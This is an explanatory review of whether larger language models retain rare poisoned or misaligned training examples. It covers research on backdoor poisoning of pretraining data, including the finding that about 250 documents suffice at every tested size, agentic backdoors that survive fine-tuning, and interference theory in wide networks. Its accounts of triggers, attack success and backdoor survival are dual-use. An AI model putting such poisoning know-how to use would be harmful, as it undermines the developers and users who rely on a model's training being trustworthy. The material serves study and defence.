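# Does scale make rare poisoned or misaligned training examples more persistent?

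## The question, and what persistence means

Data poisoning means planting text in a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are vulnerable because their developers gather most of the training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Training data has grown along with the models, so one would expect a small, fixed number of planted pages to have less and less effect.

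Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, put 250 such documents into the training text of models of four sizes. The smallest model had 600 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on about 12 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so they made up 0.0035% of that text. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, of which the same documents made up 0.00016%. The attack worked at every size, even though the documents were about twenty times more diluted in the largest model's training text than in the smallest's.

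Whether this means that scale makes rare bad examples more persistent depends on what "persistent" and "scale" mean, because each word covers several things that don't always go together.

### Training, poisoning and measurement

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training starts from arbitrary parameter values and repeats one operation, the gradient update. In each update, the training program takes a batch of text and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave the real next tokens a low probability. It then computes the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would change as each parameter changed. Finally, it shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: new θ = θ − η × gradient, where θ stands for the parameters and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

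Each training update averages over a batch of examples. Souly and colleagues ran some of their experiments on Pythia, an open family of models trained on batches of 1,024 sequences, so a single poisoned document makes up about a thousandth of a batch. Its effect on the update can be larger than that, because text the model predicts badly changes the parameters more than text it already predicts well. All updates also change the same parameters, so a step that improves the model on one kind of text can undo what it learned from another, which researchers call gradient interference.

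Training starts with pretraining, by far the longest stage, which uses a huge and loosely filtered corpus to produce a model that continues text plausibly. Fine-tuning then applies the same kind of update to much smaller and more carefully chosen data. Safety fine-tuning is the part that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a typical sequence to build a model that operates a computer's command line. They pretrained the model, then trained it to imitate good answers, then trained it on pairs of answers where one is preferable, and finally used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. If an outsider plants text in the pretraining data, its effect on the model must survive all the later stages to reach users.

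A poisoned example is a training example that someone has added or altered to change what the model learns. Often the aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because the model acts normally without the trigger. Training text can also be harmful without a trigger or an attacker, as with forum posts that praise cruelty or stories in which a machine deceives its makers. Such diffuse misaligned data can affect the model's response to any input, which makes the effect easier to notice in principle but harder to trace.

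Backdoors are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. A model that misbehaves on every input would also score 100%, so Souly and colleagues also recorded how often their Pythia models behaved normally with no trigger, and how often they behaved normally with a phrase that only resembled the trigger.

Their main pretraining runs used a different measure. The planted behaviour was producing gibberish after the trigger, so they tracked perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the work, said they chose this test because they could measure gibberish directly on a model fresh from pretraining. Compliance with harmful requests is harder to test at that stage, since a model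 that has never learned to refuse will continue harmful text with or without a trigger.

The choice of test can make a backdoor look absent or overwhelming. Hu and colleagues found that attack success was low straight after pretraining and jumped after the first round of clean fine-tuning. They explain the low initial rate by saying that the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. They also gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt showed the behaviour. That suits a threat in which an attacker gets many tries, but it inflates small probabilities. A behaviour that appears on 2% of independent attempts will appear at least once in 32 attempts about 48% of the time.

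### Count and rate

The amount of poison can be given as a count (the number of poisoned examples) or a rate (their share of the training data). The two are interchangeable for a single model, but they lead to very different estimates of risk across models.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* reports that earlier work assumed attackers would need a certain percentage of the data. At 0.1%, a rate used in earlier pretraining experiments, an attacker would need 12 million tokens, or about 7,000 documents of average length, for the 600-million-parameter model above, and 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents, for the 13-billion-parameter model. An attacker who needs a fixed percentage must plant more documents with every new generation of models, but if a fixed count is enough, the same number will do and there are more places to hide them. The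 dispute is over how scale changes the poisoning threshold, the smallest count that reliably installs a given behaviour in a given setting.

The rate is still the natural measure for some kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measures how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text when a fraction ε of its training tokens is corrupt. Compared with clean models of the same design and token budget, the relative rise in perplexity roughly follows a power law, C × ε^a, where the exponent a shifts with model size and length of training. The paper studies general decline, with larger doses of poison than backdoor work uses. A backdoor is narrower, and because clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, it offers few examples of the right response to it. There is no obvious reason why the two kinds of harm should follow the same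 rule.

### Acquisition, retention and survival

"Persistent" can mean three things when applied to a poisoned behaviour. It may mean that the model learned the behaviour at all, that the behaviour lasts from one exposure to the next while training continues on unrelated text, or that the behaviour survives later training meant to remove or override it, especially safety fine-tuning.

One of the Pythia experiments by Souly and colleagues shows how far these can diverge. A 6.9-billion-parameter model was poisoned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and attack success was close to 100%. The researchers then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates. Retention was fair, as attack success declined slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Finally, they imitated safety training by teaching poisoned Pythia models to answer in English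 even when the question was in German. Training on 2,000 examples, in 250 small updates, reduced attack success to almost zero. How strong the backdoor appeared therefore depended on when it was tested.

Models that learn a backdoor equally well won't necessarily retain it equally well either. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a plain backdoor reached 100% in both a 7-billion and a 3-billion-parameter model, then fell to 40% in the larger and 49% in the smaller after clean fine-tuning. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so the nine-point gap could easily be chance and isn't evidence that smaller models retain backdoors better. The result does show that a perfect score before clean fine-tuning is a poor predictor of the score afterward.

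Retention is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a failure to retain can look like a failure to acquire. If a model learns a little from each poisoned document but loses all of it before the next one arrives, the finished model will look as if it had never learned anything from them. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) argues that small networks often fail at rare tasks in this way, and that wider networks fail less because updates for common tasks interfere less with what they have learned about rare ones.

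### Width, parameter count and corpus size

"Larger" is just as ambiguous, since it can refer to width, parameter count or corpus size. Width is the number of units in a layer, and it determines how many features the network can hold at once. The parameter count is the total number of adjustable values, which depends on depth (the number of layers) as well as width. Corpus size is a property of the training run, not the network's architecture, but people routinely include it in "scale".

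*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula for parameter count, which is about 12 × depth × width² for layers with the usual proportions, plus a term for the vocabulary. Doubling the depth doubles the main term, and doubling the width quadruples it. Model builders normally increase both. In the model family the paper re-examines, from the smallest model to one of the largest, width grows from 512 to 5,120, depth from 8 layers to 47, and the parameter count from 42 million to about 15 billion. A trend across such a family could come from width, depth or both. Huang and colleagues, whose theory is about width, kept the depth at 16 layers in all but their smallest language model for this or a similar reason. Most poisoning studies report only the parameter count.

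Corpus size rises along with the other two because of how developers spend computing power. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best split of a fixed budget between a bigger model and more text. They described the final loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the part of the loss that no model can remove. The second term is the cost of a model that is too small and the third the cost of too little text. Computing cost is roughly 6 × N × D, so N and D compete for the same money. Pouring everything into one of them shrinks its own term and leaves the other where it was. The best split turned out to raise both in about equal proportion: twice the parameters, twice the tokens. In practice this compute-optimal training means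 about 20 tokens per parameter, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that the ratio holds up even when one counts the parameters in different ways. It is a rule about the cost of training only. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, developers deliberately train some small models far past the ratio, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

Suppose the poisoning threshold grows with corpus size D as D^a, because clean text dilutes the poison, and shrinks with model size N as 1/N^b, because larger models learn rare patterns more easily. Under compute-optimal training, D is always 20 × N, so the threshold changes as N^(a−b), and we can measure only the difference between the two exponents from a series of such models. A flat threshold could equally mean that neither effect exists or that both are strong and cancel out.

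Separating the effects of model size and corpus size requires training runs in which the two don't grow together. Souly and colleagues trained their two smaller models on half and on double the compute-optimal amount of text, which varies corpus size while model size stays fixed. Hu and colleagues instead varied model size, training models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison. That comparison is still imperfect because the smallest model gets about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25, so the smallest is much further into its training in relative terms.

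### Two opposed expectations

The case for dilution is stronger than its recent reputation suggests. In a larger dataset, a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of the data. The documents are also further apart, which leaves more updates in between that could overwrite their effect. With 250 documents scattered evenly through training, the 600-million-parameter model above meets one about every 48 million tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model meets one about every billion. At Pythia's batch size of about two million tokens, that is some 23 updates between exposures for the smaller model and about 500 for the larger. One could also argue that a larger model fits ordinary text more closely, so the poison has a better-supported default to overturn. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) presents the 250-document result as undermining the intuition that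 bigger datasets dilute the risk, but that result concerns simple backdoors, and the reasoning about overwriting might still hold for other material.

The opposite expectation is based on larger models being more sample-efficient, meaning that they learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues contrast this with dilution when framing their experiments. The interference account adds that a wider network forgets less between one rare example and the next. The first claim is about acquisition and the second is about retention, and either could be true without the other. If both hold, the longer gaps between poisoned examples in a larger training run may do little to weaken the poison's effect, because the larger network also retains more across those gaps.

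Neither claim establishes whether a planted behaviour survives safety fine-tuning. Safety fine-tuning can train directly against that behaviour, as the examples of answering German with English did, whereas the text that a rare pattern must outlast during pretraining is unrelated to it. A larger model that learns more from each poisoned document presumably also learns more from each safety example, and the sample-efficiency argument gives no reason to expect one gain to be bigger than the other.

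## How interference theory explains rare learning in wide networks

The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implies that a small model has some extra loss that no amount of training text can remove. There must therefore be some text that only a larger model predicts well, but the formula doesn't identify it. Huang and colleagues, in a May 2026 paper on the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that it is text whose patterns are rare, complex or both.

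In the model that Huang and colleagues analyse, a narrow network could represent rare patterns, but training on everything else keeps removing what it has learned about them.

### A mixture of regression tasks

The model is simple enough to solve exactly. Each training example belongs to one of K tasks, and task k comes up with probability π_k. The input x is a list of random numbers, and the network has to predict a target that depends only on certain weighted sums of the entries of x. Each set of weights defines a direction, and these directions are the task's features. Feature j of task k has a strength λ_k,j, which is how much the loss on task k falls when the network captures that feature. All the directions are perpendicular, both within a task and between tasks, so capturing one feature doesn't help with any other.

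The network has two layers. An encoder, which all tasks share, turns x into N numbers, where N is the width. A decoder then computes the prediction as a weighted sum of those numbers. Each task has its own decoder, and the training program always uses the one that matches the task. If there are more than N features, the encoder can't pass them all on, and no decoder can recover what it drops.

Suppose the decoders make the best of what they receive. The loss on a task is then the total strength of the features that the encoder fails to capture, and the overall loss weights each task by its frequency. In matrix form,

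L(U) = Tr(M) − Tr(UᵀMU), with M = Σ π_k λ_k,j b_k,j b_k,jᵀ

where U holds the encoder's N directions, b_k,j is the direction of feature j of task k, and the sum runs over all features of all tasks. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Tr(M) is the loss of a network that captures nothing, and Tr(UᵀMU) is the part of that loss which the encoder saves.

### The features that the best encoder keeps

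Capturing feature j of task k reduces the overall loss by

u_k,j = π_k × λ_k,j

which is the feature's utility. Because the features are perpendicular, these savings simply add up. The best encoder of width N therefore keeps the N features with the highest utility, and its loss is the total utility of the rest. An encoder could also use directions that blend several features, but a standard result in linear algebra, Ky Fan's maximum principle, rules out any gain from blending. Statisticians will recognise the solution as principal component analysis, with each task weighted by its frequency.

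Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the examples and has four features, with strengths 1, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01. Multiplying each strength by the task's frequency gives utilities of 0.99, 0.2475, 0.0396 and 0.0099. A rare task makes up the other 1% and has a single feature of strength 2, so its utility is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. At width 3, the best encoder keeps the three strongest common features and drops the rare one, for a loss of 0.02 + 0.0099 = 0.0299. Keeping the rare feature instead of the third common one would raise the loss to 0.0495. At width 4, the best encoder also keeps the rare feature, because its utility is higher than that of the fourth common feature, and the loss falls to 0.0099.

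The rare feature is the strongest of the five within its own task, and a network of width 3 fails to learn it only because that task is so infrequent. At width 4, the network learns it instead of a feature whose task is 99 times as frequent. Whether a network learns a feature therefore depends on both the feature's strength within its task and the task's frequency.

More data doesn't help either, so a small model can miss a rare feature permanently. Because utilities are averages over the mixture and don't depend on the number of examples, the best width-3 encoder lacks the rare feature however long training runs.

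### How updates for common tasks fade

The utility rule describes where training should end, but not what happens along the way when the encoder has learned a little of the rare feature and is then trained only on common examples for a while. What happens then depends on how strongly the common examples still change the encoder.

Huang and colleagues measure what is left to learn about the common tasks by the residual, δ, which is the loss on those tasks weighted by their frequencies. They prove that the gradient G which the common tasks produce at the encoder satisfies

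‖G‖ ≤ 2√(λ₁ δ)

where ‖G‖ is the overall size of the gradient and λ₁, with its single subscript, is the highest utility among the common features.

The proof starts from the gradient, which is 2(I − P)M_c U up to sign. Here M_c is the common tasks' part of M, and P projects onto the directions that the encoder already captures. Multiplying by I − P removes everything the encoder has captured, so only the signal it is missing can produce an update. Splitting M_c into two square roots then gives one factor of size √δ, which comes from the missing signal, and another no larger than √λ₁.

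In the example above, λ₁ is 0.99. When the encoder has captured only the first common feature, the residual is 0.297 and the bound on the gradient is about 1.08. When it has captured three, the residual is 0.0099 and the bound is about 0.20. When it has captured all four, both are zero. Because of the square root, a thirtyfold drop in the residual lowers the bound by a factor of only five or six, so the gradient can fade much more slowly than the residual.

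A network wide enough to learn its common tasks completely therefore stops getting updates from them, so whatever it has learned about a rare task stays in place. When the residual is exactly zero, the network makes no error on any common input, so the update is zero for each common example, not just on average.

The bound guarantees weak interference when the residual is small, but interference can also be weak when the residual is large. If an encoder captures some common features exactly and misses others altogether, the average gradient from the common tasks is zero even though the residual is positive.

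Weak gradients can also produce sizeable updates. Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, divides each parameter's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, which can scale a uniformly weak signal back up. Huang and colleagues still found the pattern that the theory predicts in synthetic experiments with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the rescaling doesn't seem to stop the mechanism in that setting.

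### The critical width

Whether a rare feature can get into a full encoder is a question about one direction at a time. Start with an encoder that has spent all N directions on common features. Tilt one of them, whose feature has utility μ_i, by an angle θ toward the rare feature. The loss changes by

ΔL = (μ_i − π_r λ_r) × sin²θ

where π_r λ_r is the utility of the rare feature. If that utility is higher than μ_i, any tilt lowers the loss, and training continues it until the direction points entirely at the rare feature. If it is lower, any tilt raises the loss, and training reverses it. The cheapest direction to give up is the one with the weakest common feature, so a rare feature holds its place only if

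π_r λ_r > μ_N

where μ_N is the utility of the weakest common feature kept. The critical width of a rare feature is the smallest width at which this holds, which is one more than the number of features with higher utility.

Three features outrank the rare one in the worked example, so its critical width is 4. At width 3, tilting the weakest common direction by 30 degrees raises the loss by (0.0396 − 0.02) × 0.25, or about 0.005. At width 4, the same tilt lowers the loss by about 0.0025. The loss rises steadily with the tilt at width 3 and falls steadily at width 4. At width 3, training therefore tends to remove a partly learned rare feature, however much of it the network has learned.

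Critical widths can be much larger than the number of tasks, because a rare feature ranks behind the minor features of common tasks as well as the major ones. Suppose there are 32 tasks with 32 features each. The frequency of the kth task is proportional to 1/k², and the strength of its jth feature is proportional to 1/j², so the feature's utility is proportional to 1/(k × j)². Then 113 features outrank the best feature of the last task, so a network needs a width of at least 114 to retain any feature of that task. If each task had only one feature, a width of 32 would be enough.

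### One neuron and two tasks

The smallest case shows the forgetting itself. Let the encoder be a single neuron with one direction, and let there be two tasks with one feature each, a for the common task and b for the rare one. The neuron's direction is

u = cos θ × a + sin θ × b

The neuron serves only the common task at θ = 0° and only the rare task at θ = 90°. The loss is sin²θ on the common task and cos²θ on the rare task. With learning rate η, one update on a common example subtracts η sin 2θ from θ, and one update on a rare example adds the same amount.

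These steps are equal and opposite, so the direction in which the neuron drifts depends on how often each task appears. If the common task appears with probability p and the rare one with probability q, the average change per update is η(q − p) sin 2θ. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, this is −0.8η sin 2θ, which is negative at every angle between 0 and 90 degrees, so even a neuron that starts almost fully aligned with the rare task will drift back to the common one.

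The drift has a simple form near θ = 0, where sin 2θ is about 2θ. Each common update multiplies θ by 1 − 2η, so after G common updates in a row,

θ_G ≈ (1 − 2η)^G × θ_0 ≈ e^(−2ηG) × θ_0

With η = 0.01, the neuron loses 2% of its remaining rare alignment at each step, and half of it in about 35 steps. About 13% is left after 100 steps, and less than 0.01% after 500.

Huang and colleagues call the result an update-and-forget loop, and it can almost completely block learning. If every rare example adds the same amount of alignment and 100 common updates follow each one, the network's alignment just after an exposure never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.135), or about 1.16 times what a single example adds, however many rare examples it gets. With gaps of 10 updates, the limit would be about 5.5 times. Without any decay, the total would keep growing with each example. The actual neuron learns even less than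 this calculation suggests, because its step on a rare example is proportional to sin 2θ, which is tiny when there is little alignment.

Only the product of η and G appears in the exponent, so a lower learning rate makes the rare alignment last for more updates, but it also reduces what the network learns from each example. Marek, Cho, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report a similar trade-off in *Forgetting in Language Models*. When they trained finished language models on new material, low learning rates reduced forgetting but took many more steps.

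With a second neuron, one neuron can align with the common feature a while the other points elsewhere, perhaps tilted slightly toward b. The encoder then captures a fully, so the common task's loss and residual are both zero. By the bound above, the common task's gradient is at most 2√(1 × 0) = 0. Each common update therefore multiplies the rare alignment by 1, instead of 0.98 as with one neuron, and 500 common updates leave it unchanged. The next rare example adds to the alignment from earlier ones.

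Huang and colleagues simulated a similar pair of networks, with 90% of examples from the common task and 10% from the rare one. The common task took over in the one-neuron network, while in the two-neuron network each neuron specialised in one task. Alignment with the rare task then rose to nearly 1 and stayed there in the two-neuron network.

The second neuron helps only because the common task has a single feature. In the four-feature example, a second neuron would learn the common feature with utility 0.2475, and a third would learn the common feature with utility 0.0396. Width protects a rare feature only if it exceeds what the more useful features take up, so a large network can still forget the rare feature if its common tasks have enough useful features. Even a wide network has to learn the common tasks first, because the residual is high early in training and the updates from those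 tasks are still strong.

### The synthetic experiments

To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained two-layer networks of this kind on mixtures of 32 tasks, or 16 in some runs, with 1,024 numbers in each input. In most runs, the kth most common task had a frequency proportional to 1/k². The most common of 32 tasks then makes up about 62% of the observations and the rarest about 0.06%. With 16 tasks, the rarest makes up about 0.25%.

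They scored each task by the share of its signal that the encoder captured. An encoder with random directions captures some of any task's signal by chance (12.5% at width 128, for instance), so they rescaled the score to put chance at 0 and full capture at 1.

The strictest test of the utility rule used 32 tasks, each with one feature of equal strength. Utility then depends only on frequency, so the k-th most common task should first be learned at width k. The test covered networks of 17 widths from 1 to 64 and recorded the smallest width at which the encoder captured more than half of each feature. The results matched the prediction as closely as the spacing of the tested widths allowed.

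The rule also held for tasks with several features. When rarer tasks were also more complex, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning. The third feature of the most complex task had enough utility for networks to learn it before some minor features of more common tasks. Ranking the features by utility still correctly predicted the loss on each task. When a network was too narrow to learn a task, its loss on that task stayed at or near that of a network that had learned nothing about it, even after a million updates, ten times the usual number.

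The residual also behaved as expected. In narrow networks, the common tasks still had a large residual, and scores on rare tasks were no better than chance. The score on the rarest task rose steeply once the residual fell below the value the theory gives for that task's critical width. This is weaker evidence for the interference account than it looks, because widening the encoder both lowers the residual and adds room for more features, so the utility rule alone would predict the same curve.

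Huang and colleagues ran a further experiment to separate the effect of retention from that of capacity. They withheld the rare task for G updates and then put all the missed examples into one batch, so that the task's long-run frequency was the same for every G. At a frequency of 0.06% and a batch size of 512, that batch contains about 20 rare examples when G is 64 and nearly 400 when G is 1,280. They tested six values of G in this range at widths from 32 to 256.

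The final score for the rare task fell as the gap between injections grew, at every width, and it fell much more steeply in narrow networks. The utility rule alone can't account for this, because it contains frequencies but no gaps. The training curves show why the gap mattered. In a narrow network, the score jumped after each injection and decayed almost to zero before the next one, and this repeated until training ended. A wide network kept most of each gain and built on it. Networks of medium width learned the task only when the gaps were short.

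The researchers capped the size of the gradient at each update, which may exaggerate the effect of the gap. Under this cap, one batch with hundreds of rare examples may teach a network less than the same examples would if they were spread out. That could explain some of the decline at all widths, but it doesn't obviously explain the difference between narrow and wide networks or the decay between injections.

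### What the model leaves out

The exact results rest on assumptions that no language model satisfies, including that the network is linear. A linear encoder of width N can represent at most N perpendicular features, which is why it either keeps a feature or evicts it completely. Nonlinear networks can represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) attribute the benefit of width in language models to superposition. If they are right, extra width may reduce the overlap between features rather than make room for new ones, and a rare feature would fade gradually as width decreases, with no sharp critical width.

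The tasks in the model are also perpendicular, so a rare task has nothing in common with the frequent ones. Real tasks share a great deal, and the theory doesn't cover the effects of that overlap. A rare language that shares many word roots with English would get some support from English text, so common updates could strengthen a rare feature as well as erode it. Overlap could also harm the rare feature if a common task needs the same direction for a different answer.

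Each task has its own decoder, and because the task is known, the right decoder is always used. Updates from common tasks can therefore damage only the shared encoder. A language model has to infer the task from the text, and it produces every answer through the same output layer. Interference in that layer could destroy a rare behaviour even when earlier layers still contain the features it needs.

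It is hard to predict whether these omissions make the theory too optimistic or too pessimistic about wide networks, so the language-model runs in the same paper are important. Huang and colleagues present interference as one part of the explanation for the effect of scale. They regard it as complementary to the explanations that larger models can represent more and learn more from each example.

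### Catastrophic interference and gradient starvation

Researchers have long studied this problem as catastrophic interference, in which a network forgets one task as it learns another. Most of that work deals with tasks in sequence. Huang and colleagues apply the idea to a single mixed stream of data, treating each stretch between two rare examples as a short sequence, and they add width as the variable that determines how much the network forgets. They don't claim that width is the only remedy. Other researchers have reduced interference by editing the updates, for example by removing the part of one task's gradient that conflicts with another's.

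Around the same time, Marek and colleagues found that having a language model rehearse text it had generated almost eliminated forgetting, unless pretraining had already brought the model close to saturation. A nearly saturated model could absorb new information only by overwriting old information. Spare capacity therefore seems to depend on how much a model has already learned as well as on its size.

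Gradient starvation is easy to confuse with interference, because it also involves common features, rare features and vanishing gradients. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In their set-up, every example of a class contains a common feature, and a small share also contain a rare feature that would identify the class equally well. Once the network classifies the examples by the common feature, its error on them is small, so little gradient remains for learning the rare one.

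They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if 10% of the examples contain the rare feature and training stops when the network is 99.99% confident about every example of the class, the network will be at most 72% confident when shown the rare feature alone (50% is chance). They also trained an image classifier on brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats. It scored 100% on test pictures altered in the same way but 43.2% on the unaltered originals, because it had learned brightness and almost nothing about the animals.

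Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues later defined the effect exactly in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Feature A starves feature B if strengthening A reduces the trained network's response to B. They proved that the stronger feature starves the weaker in a linearised network with two features of unequal strength that occur in the same examples.

In both theories, a well-learned common feature produces weak gradients, but this has opposite effects on rare features. Under starvation, the network could learn the rare feature only from examples whose gradients have faded, so it never does. In the mixture model, the rare task has its own examples. Success on the common tasks doesn't lower its error on those examples, so the network can still learn from them, and the fading of the common gradients only removes a source of damage. Huang and colleagues blur this difference when they describe starvation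 as the gradient of an infrequent task going to zero. For both images and poisoned documents, the outcome depends on whether the network can already predict the examples that contain the rare feature without using that feature.

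## Evidence that larger networks forget less

The theory's exact results come from a small linear network with perpendicular tasks. To test whether language models behave similarly, Huang and colleagues added rare, made-up tasks to the training text of models of five sizes. The larger models learned rarer tasks and kept more between exposures, as the theory predicts. Earlier experiments, mostly on image classifiers, gave conflicting results on whether size reduces forgetting. A recent study of small language models suggests that a model's unused capacity may matter more than its size.

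### Made-up tasks in real training text

OLMo is a family of language models whose developers publish the code and training text. Huang and colleagues used that code to train models of five widths on up to 210 billion tokens. The text and its order matched the start of a released OLMo model's training.

| Model | Parameters | Width | Tokens per parameter in a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 7.0 million | 64 | 30,000 |
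| 20M | 28.8 million | 192 | 7,300 |
| 300M | 371 million | 1,024 | 570 |
| 1B | 1.28 billion | 2,048 | 164 |
| 4B | 4.71 billion | 4,096 | 45 |

In a full training run, all five models exceed the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest by a factor of about 1,500.

Both made-up tasks use 100 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, each standing for a hidden number from 0 to 99. Each example has three tokens. In the comparison task, the third token shows whether the first token's number is smaller than the second's. In "address analyze pony", for instance, "pony" means that it is. In the addition task, the third token's number is the sum of the first two numbers modulo 100, so 70 plus 50 gives 20.

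A model could learn the hidden numbers only from the injected examples, because ordinary text gives no information about them. The researchers controlled how many of these examples the model was trained on. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and they kept half for testing, so a model that had only memorised its training pairs would have to guess on the rest.

The frequency ranged from about a thousand examples per batch down to one every ten batches. Over 50,000 batches, the lowest frequency gives 5,000 exposures, or about one per training pair.

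Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models did, and they did better on the pairs they had never seen. On the addition task, only the larger models showed grokking, and only at the higher frequencies. In grokking, a model first memorises its training examples and much later starts to get new ones right.

The researchers also tracked two tasks that occur naturally in the corpus: completing "it has increased from x to" with a bigger number, and adding two numbers below 100. Each model learned the natural tasks and the injected comparison task in order of frequency, which suggests that the injected task isn't a special case.

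A larger model might do better on rare tasks only because it learns everything faster. To check this, Huang and colleagues compared models at the points in training where they predicted ordinary text equally well. With 10 to 100 task examples per batch, models of all sizes had roughly the same task loss at these points. With one example per batch, larger models had a lower task loss than smaller models with the same loss on ordinary text, and the smaller models' task losses levelled off one after another.

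Sample efficiency can therefore explain the benefit of size for moderately rare tasks, but not for the rarest in this comparison. However, this conclusion is based on a single frequency. At that frequency, the larger models also did better with the same amount of compute, even though they processed less text and so saw fewer examples of the task.

The researchers also repeated the gap test they had run on the synthetic networks, this time injecting N examples every N batches, with N between 1 and 100. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long gaps left the models with a higher task loss. When 100 examples arrived every 100 batches, larger models kept more of what they had learned.

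Using the same learning-rate schedule for all five models could exaggerate the effect of size. The best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider, so the schedule may have suited some sizes better than others.

### Features and gradients inside the models

Huang and colleagues looked for the hidden numbers in the models' internal activity. For the comparison task, they found a single direction in the first layer's output along which the 100 tokens lie in order. They copied a token's position along that direction from one example into another. In 96% of cases, the model's answer changed as if they had swapped the token itself, so the model was using this ordering.

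Models that solve the addition task typically represent numbers as positions around circles and add them by adding angles. The researchers counted these circular patterns across the layers.

The ordering and the circular patterns appeared faster in larger models and at higher task frequencies. The larger models had therefore learned the structure of the tasks and not just a list of answers. These measurements don't show whether the small models lacked the capacity for the features or kept losing them.

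Gradients are closer to the mechanism. In a study of image classifiers, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, set out how an update for one task affects another. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two tasks, one small update on task 2 changes the loss on task 1 by about

ΔL₁ ≈ −η ⟨g₁, g₂⟩

where η is the learning rate and ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ is the inner product of the gradients. The inner product is positive if the gradients point in similar directions, negative if they oppose each other and zero if they are perpendicular. An update for task 2 therefore damages task 1 when the gradients conflict, and leaves it almost untouched when they are perpendicular.

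Huang and colleagues measured this overlap as cosine similarity, the inner product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. They calculated it between the comparison task's gradient over all 10,000 pairs and the gradient from the ordinary text in each batch. The similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model and about 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1B model.

In batches that contained task examples, the similarity between the task's direction and the gradient of the whole batch was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1B model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300M model. In the 20M model, the similarity varied widely from batch to batch, and most of it came from the ordinary text.

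These numbers fit the interference account but don't test its central claim. The theorem in the previous section concerns the size of the common tasks' gradients, which shrinks as the network learns those tasks. Cosine similarity measures only direction. The OLMo result therefore shows that updates from ordinary text pointed away from the rare task's direction in the larger model, but it doesn't show whether those updates had shrunk.

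By the formula above, a positive overlap means that training on ordinary text slightly lowers the rare task's loss, so an average overlap of 0.10 is not in itself a sign of damage. The spread is more informative because it measures how much the overlap varied between ordinary batches, and it was far larger in the small model.

Some of that difference comes from geometry. Two random directions in d dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√d, and a neuron in the 1B model has about 11 times as many incoming weights as one in the 20M model. If the researchers compared equal numbers of neurons, chance alone would make the spread about 3.3 times smaller in the larger model, compared with the 4.5 times they observed. Less accidental overlap is still a benefit of width, but it is different from the fading of gradients that the theorem describes.

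The gradient measurements also cover only a small part of each network. The researchers chose the neurons with the largest gradients in the first layer's feed-forward block, because that block had the strongest effect on answers to the comparison task. Interference could differ in other layers.

Huang and colleagues note that they didn't test larger models, over-trained models or extreme frequencies. The small models in the table were over-trained by the usual measure of tokens per parameter, so the untested case is large models trained for a very long time. Even the rarest setting included 5,000 exposures per model, twenty times the 250 documents in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, although each exposure was only three tokens long.

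### Conflicting results from image classifiers

Most earlier evidence on network size and forgetting comes from continual learning, in which researchers train a network on one task, then on another, and measure how much accuracy it loses on the first. The standard tests use small pictures divided into groups of classes. A network might first learn to tell apart aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and then dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks.

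Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran this test on three types of image classifier and varied their width, changing the number of parameters about tenfold. They trained every network until it classified all its training pictures correctly. Wider networks did better on each task, but the percentage of accuracy they lost on the first task hardly depended on width.

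The same study found that most forgetting happened in the layers closest to the output, while the early layers stayed fairly stable. If language models are similar, the worst interference is unlikely to be in the first layer. It also found that forgetting was worst when the two tasks were moderately similar. Such tasks use the same features for different answers, whereas very similar tasks need much the same features and answers, and very different tasks use separate features. The theory considers perpendicular tasks, so it leaves out this middle case.

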